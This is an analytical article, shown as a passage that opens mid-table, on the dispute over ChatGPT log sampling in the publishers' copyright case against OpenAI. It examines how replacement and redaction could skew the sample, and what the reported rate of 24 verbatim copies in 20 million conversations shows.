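| Replacement | OpenAI substituted other conversations for the deleted ones and for 731,402 more, which skewed the sample | The 731,402 had a "processing error" | No finding |
| Redaction | Redactions still hide the publishers' names and web domains | They were "intentionally robust" | Wang called the December version "unusable" |
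| Earlier samples | OpenAI already had more than 80 million de-identified conversations and tools to search them, but told the court it could not search its logs | It did not mislead anyone; the 78 million are incomplete and unrepresentative, and had been open to inspection since April 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs; no finding that it misled the court |

Wang also found that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had impeded questioning of its main witness on the logs, and she ordered a second deposition. That finding supports the publishers' complaint about delay but does not show that the sample is skewed.

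The allegation about searching matters most for the choice of method. OpenAI keeps chats in searchable tables for about 30 days before it compresses or deletes them. The publishers argue that it could have searched each month's chats for their articles before then. If so, the parties could have counted the matches in all the chats logged in those months, including ones that users later deleted, and would have had less need for a sample. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it would have to build a custom system to search a large set of logs in this way.

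The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. OpenAI's web page on the case listed no ruling on it as of 25 November 2026. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that all three companies asked for judgment in their favour in early September, ahead of a possible trial. Those requests were also undecided in late October.

### How replacement can break a random draw

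If the "over a million" deleted conversations number only slightly more than a million, they and the 731,402 with processing errors add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7% of the sample. The motion rounds this up to 10%.

Replacing lost conversations restores the size of a sample but may not restore its composition. If OpenAI lost the 1.73 million conversations for reasons unrelated to their content and drew the substitutes at random from the same months, the sample would be practically as good as before. But if users were more likely to delete chats that contained copied articles, the sample would still have too few of those chats, because the substitutes were drawn only from chats that had survived.

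If, for example, the lost conversations contained 12 copies per million, ten times the rate in the rest, the 1.73 million lost would have contained about 21 copies, but their substitutes contain only 2. The original sample would then have yielded about 43 copies instead of 24.

Processing errors can have the same effect even if nobody deletes anything. Suppose that 10% of conversations use web search, and that processing fails for 20% of these and 1.8% of the others. The overall failure rate is then 3.6%, close to the actual 3.7%. If OpenAI replaces each failure with a random conversation, and draws again whenever a substitute fails, the share that use web search falls from 10% to 8.3%. Random substitutes don't correct this because they go through the same faulty process.

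The publishers claim that something like this happened, and that the substitutions left conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web underrepresented. In these conversations, ChatGPT can retrieve a current article and use it to write a reply. The publishers' expert estimated the effect, but the estimate is redacted in the public version of their motion. The collections of 78 million and 10 million cannot make up for this, because they contain no conversations of this kind.

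Keeping lost items in the sample and marking them as missing is safer, because an analyst can then calculate how much they could change the result.

### How redaction can hide copied text

The 20 million conversations contain 19 billion redactions, an average of 950 per conversation. These redactions make copied text harder to find, because searches for it rely on matching runs of identical words, and one masked word breaks a run.

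Suppose a search counts only matching runs of at least 20 words, and the redaction tool independently masks each word with a probability of 10%. A copied passage of exactly 20 words stays intact with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A copied passage of 40 words has a 36% chance of keeping an unbroken run of at least 20. If the tool masks each word with a probability of 1% instead, the chances rise to 82% and 98%.

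The damage is probably greater for news than for most other text. Articles are full of names, places and dates, so a tool designed to remove personal details will mask more of an article than of a recipe or a piece of code. Searches for conversations about a particular newspaper also fail when bylines, outlet names and web addresses are masked. The searches may therefore be most likely to miss the conversations that the publishers need.

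Redaction can also make copied passages look shorter than they were. One masked word in the middle of an 80-word copy splits it into two runs of about 40 words. The longest verbatim matches that OpenAI reports from the experts' searches are 29 and 43 words long. Some of these could be fragments of longer copies.

OpenAI could measure what share of copied passages the search misses after redaction, without showing anyone a private conversation. It could insert 1,000 passages from the publishers' articles into test conversations, redact those conversations with the same tool and run the same search. If the search found 600 of the passages, the 24 copies found in the real sample would imply a total of about 40.

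### Which records would settle the questions

Most of the disputes are about which conversation went where, so lists of identifiers could resolve them:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Was the original selection random? | The metadata list, the identifiers the publishers picked, and the rule or random seed they used |
| Did OpenAI delete sampled conversations after the order? | The time and cause of deletion for each missing identifier |
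| Did the substitutes change the mix? | Each lost identifier paired with its substitute, with the date, length, model and use of web search for both |
| Did redaction hide copies? | The unredacted conversations under the same identifiers, for a neutral expert to search |
| Do deleted chats differ? | The deletion status of every row in the test, with its hits |
| Do the earlier collections add new evidence? | Identifiers for all three collections, to find any overlap |

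Only the test for redaction requires processing the text of the conversations, and the expert could report just the counts. OpenAI has told the publishers that it cannot restore the deleted conversations. But the metadata list it gave them in 2025 should still contain the dates of the deleted conversations, so an analyst could check whether the losses were concentrated in particular months.

These comparisons require identifiers that still match. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that, according to court filings, OpenAI hashed the conversation identifiers. If the publishers know the method, they can still find matches by hashing the identifiers on their own list and looking for the same codes. If OpenAI added a secret value before hashing, only OpenAI can match the lists, and it would have to supply a table linking the original identifiers to the hashed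 ones.

### What 24 copies in 20 million conversations show

OpenAI's request for judgment, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. OpenAI repeated the figure on 23 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

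The rate is 24 divided by 20 million, or 1.2 per million, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. If OpenAI kept 40 billion logs, the minimum that the court's percentage implies, the full set would contain about 48,000 such copies (95% interval 32,000 to 72,000). OpenAI can therefore fairly call the copying extremely rare, even if the publishers could fairly point to tens of thousands of copies.

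OpenAI also reports rates from the publishers' own experts. The last column shows how many copies in 20 million conversations would give each rate.

| Expert for | Reported rate | Per million | Copies in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 | 4 |
| CIR | 0.000008% | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

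The first two rates agree closely, which suggests that OpenAI's expert did not use an unusually narrow search. But the last rate cannot come from counting conversations in this sample, because even one copy in 20 million would give a higher rate, 0.000005%. The Intercept's expert must have divided by a larger number, perhaps a count of prompt-output pairs or of conversations from the additional 88 million. The rates also cover different sets of articles, so a lower rate does not mean that ChatGPT is less likely to copy that publisher's articles.

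The interval of 0.8 to 1.8 accounts only for chance in a random draw of independent items. It leaves out uncertainty about how the publishers selected the conversations, how the substitutions changed the mix and how many copies the redactions hid. If the 24 instances came from 12 conversations, two in each, the interval would widen to about 0.7 to 2.1.

The invented examples above show roughly how far these problems could shift the rate. If the lost conversations had ten times the usual number of copies and the search missed 40% of all copies, the corrected rate would be about 3.6 per million. That is three times the reported rate and well outside its interval, but copying would still be very rare. Copying would be common only if the lost or redacted conversations differed from the rest far more than in these examples.

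Changing the definition of a match could affect the figure more. The 24 matches are verbatim copies, but the publishers also complain of close summaries, which an exact search would not find. A lower minimum length would add matches, some of them stock phrases or ordinary quotations. The search also covered only the works in the suit, which number 10.8 million according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. ChatGPT may also reproduce articles from publishers that have not sued. The rate of 1.2 per million is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT copies news in general.

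Both sides also ran tests with their own prompts. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in more than 68,000 replies. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a copying rate of up to 44 per million replies even if the replies were independent, so the test adds little to the evidence from the logs. In a second test, prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles recovered an average of 2.3% of the articles' text.

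Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis ran more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they obtained partial copies of less than 2.6% of those publishers' works, which could still be as many as 280,000 articles. On average, they recovered less than 4.4% of the text of each one. Like the investigators' prompts in the lyrics case, these tests do not show how often ordinary users received copies.
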